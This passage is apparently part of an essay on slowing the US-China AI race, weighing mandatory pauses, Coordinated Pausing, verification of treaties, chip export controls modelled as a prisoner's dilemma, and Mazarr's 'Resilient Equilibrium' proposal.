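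The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could make its companies slow down almost immediately. Its simplest option is a temporary mandatory pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. That would end the companies' prisoner's dilemma if the government could detect secret work.

People who want a slower pace still have to agree on how to define it. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, while OpenAI wants thresholds based on a system's capabilities. These proposals resemble the two rival safety tests. A fixed wait is easy to measure, but 90 days might be far too long for one model and too short for another. Thresholds follow the danger more closely, if anyone can measure it. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast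 *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

An older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, avoids part of this dispute by tying pauses to failed tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. Developers still have to agree on the tests. The scheme also needs evaluators, because the developer of a failed model would have a reason to hide the result.

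Even an agreed standard between the two countries would be difficult to check. Amodei's September plan describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the SALT treaties. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. So the levels that would slow the race most are also the hardest to verify, and the easiest is a ban on biological weapons that both governments might observe without an agreement.

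Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls throughout. The New Indian Express argues, using Roussel and colleagues' model, that a lagging China will stop racing only if it fears catastrophe more, and that cutting off its chips won't increase that fear. That is correct, but the controls could still reduce the danger. In the model, if the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 38 percent to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from about 6 percent to about 1 percent.

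The controls apply whether or not China races, so they don't penalize racing. If they lower China's payoff by 2.5 in every cell of the prisoner's dilemma table, racing is still better than holding back by as much as before. Suppose instead that they lowered it by 2.5 only when China raced. If Washington held back, China would get 2.5 from racing and 3 from holding back. If Washington raced, China would get −1.5 from racing and 0 from holding back. China would therefore hold back whatever Washington did. To create that incentive, Washington would have to promise to lift the controls in return for verified restraint. Trump has suggested only that he might sell China a better chip in two or three years, when it is no longer the most advanced.

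Mazarr proposes a different kind of restraint, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and both would keep investing in AI so that neither fell decisively behind. They would also gather better intelligence on each other's progress and make their societies harder to damage, through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and AI systems spread across many sites. He thinks the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when the critical moment had come.

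This would reassure a government that was afraid of attack, but it would do little for one that wanted the race to slow down. Resilience makes a country that has fallen behind less exposed, which raises S and lowers the critical belief. But if it also makes mutual racing safer and raises P by as much, the critical belief doesn't change. Resilience makes restraint easier only if it gives more protection to a country that has stopped while the other races than to countries that are both racing, or if it reduces what a country can gain by racing alone.

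Mazarr's proposal also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. He believes neither government currently expects such a moment, which is hard to reconcile with "Whoever wins AI, wins". A government that did expect one would have the strongest reason to attack just before its rival pulled ahead, so a promise not to attack would be least reliable then.
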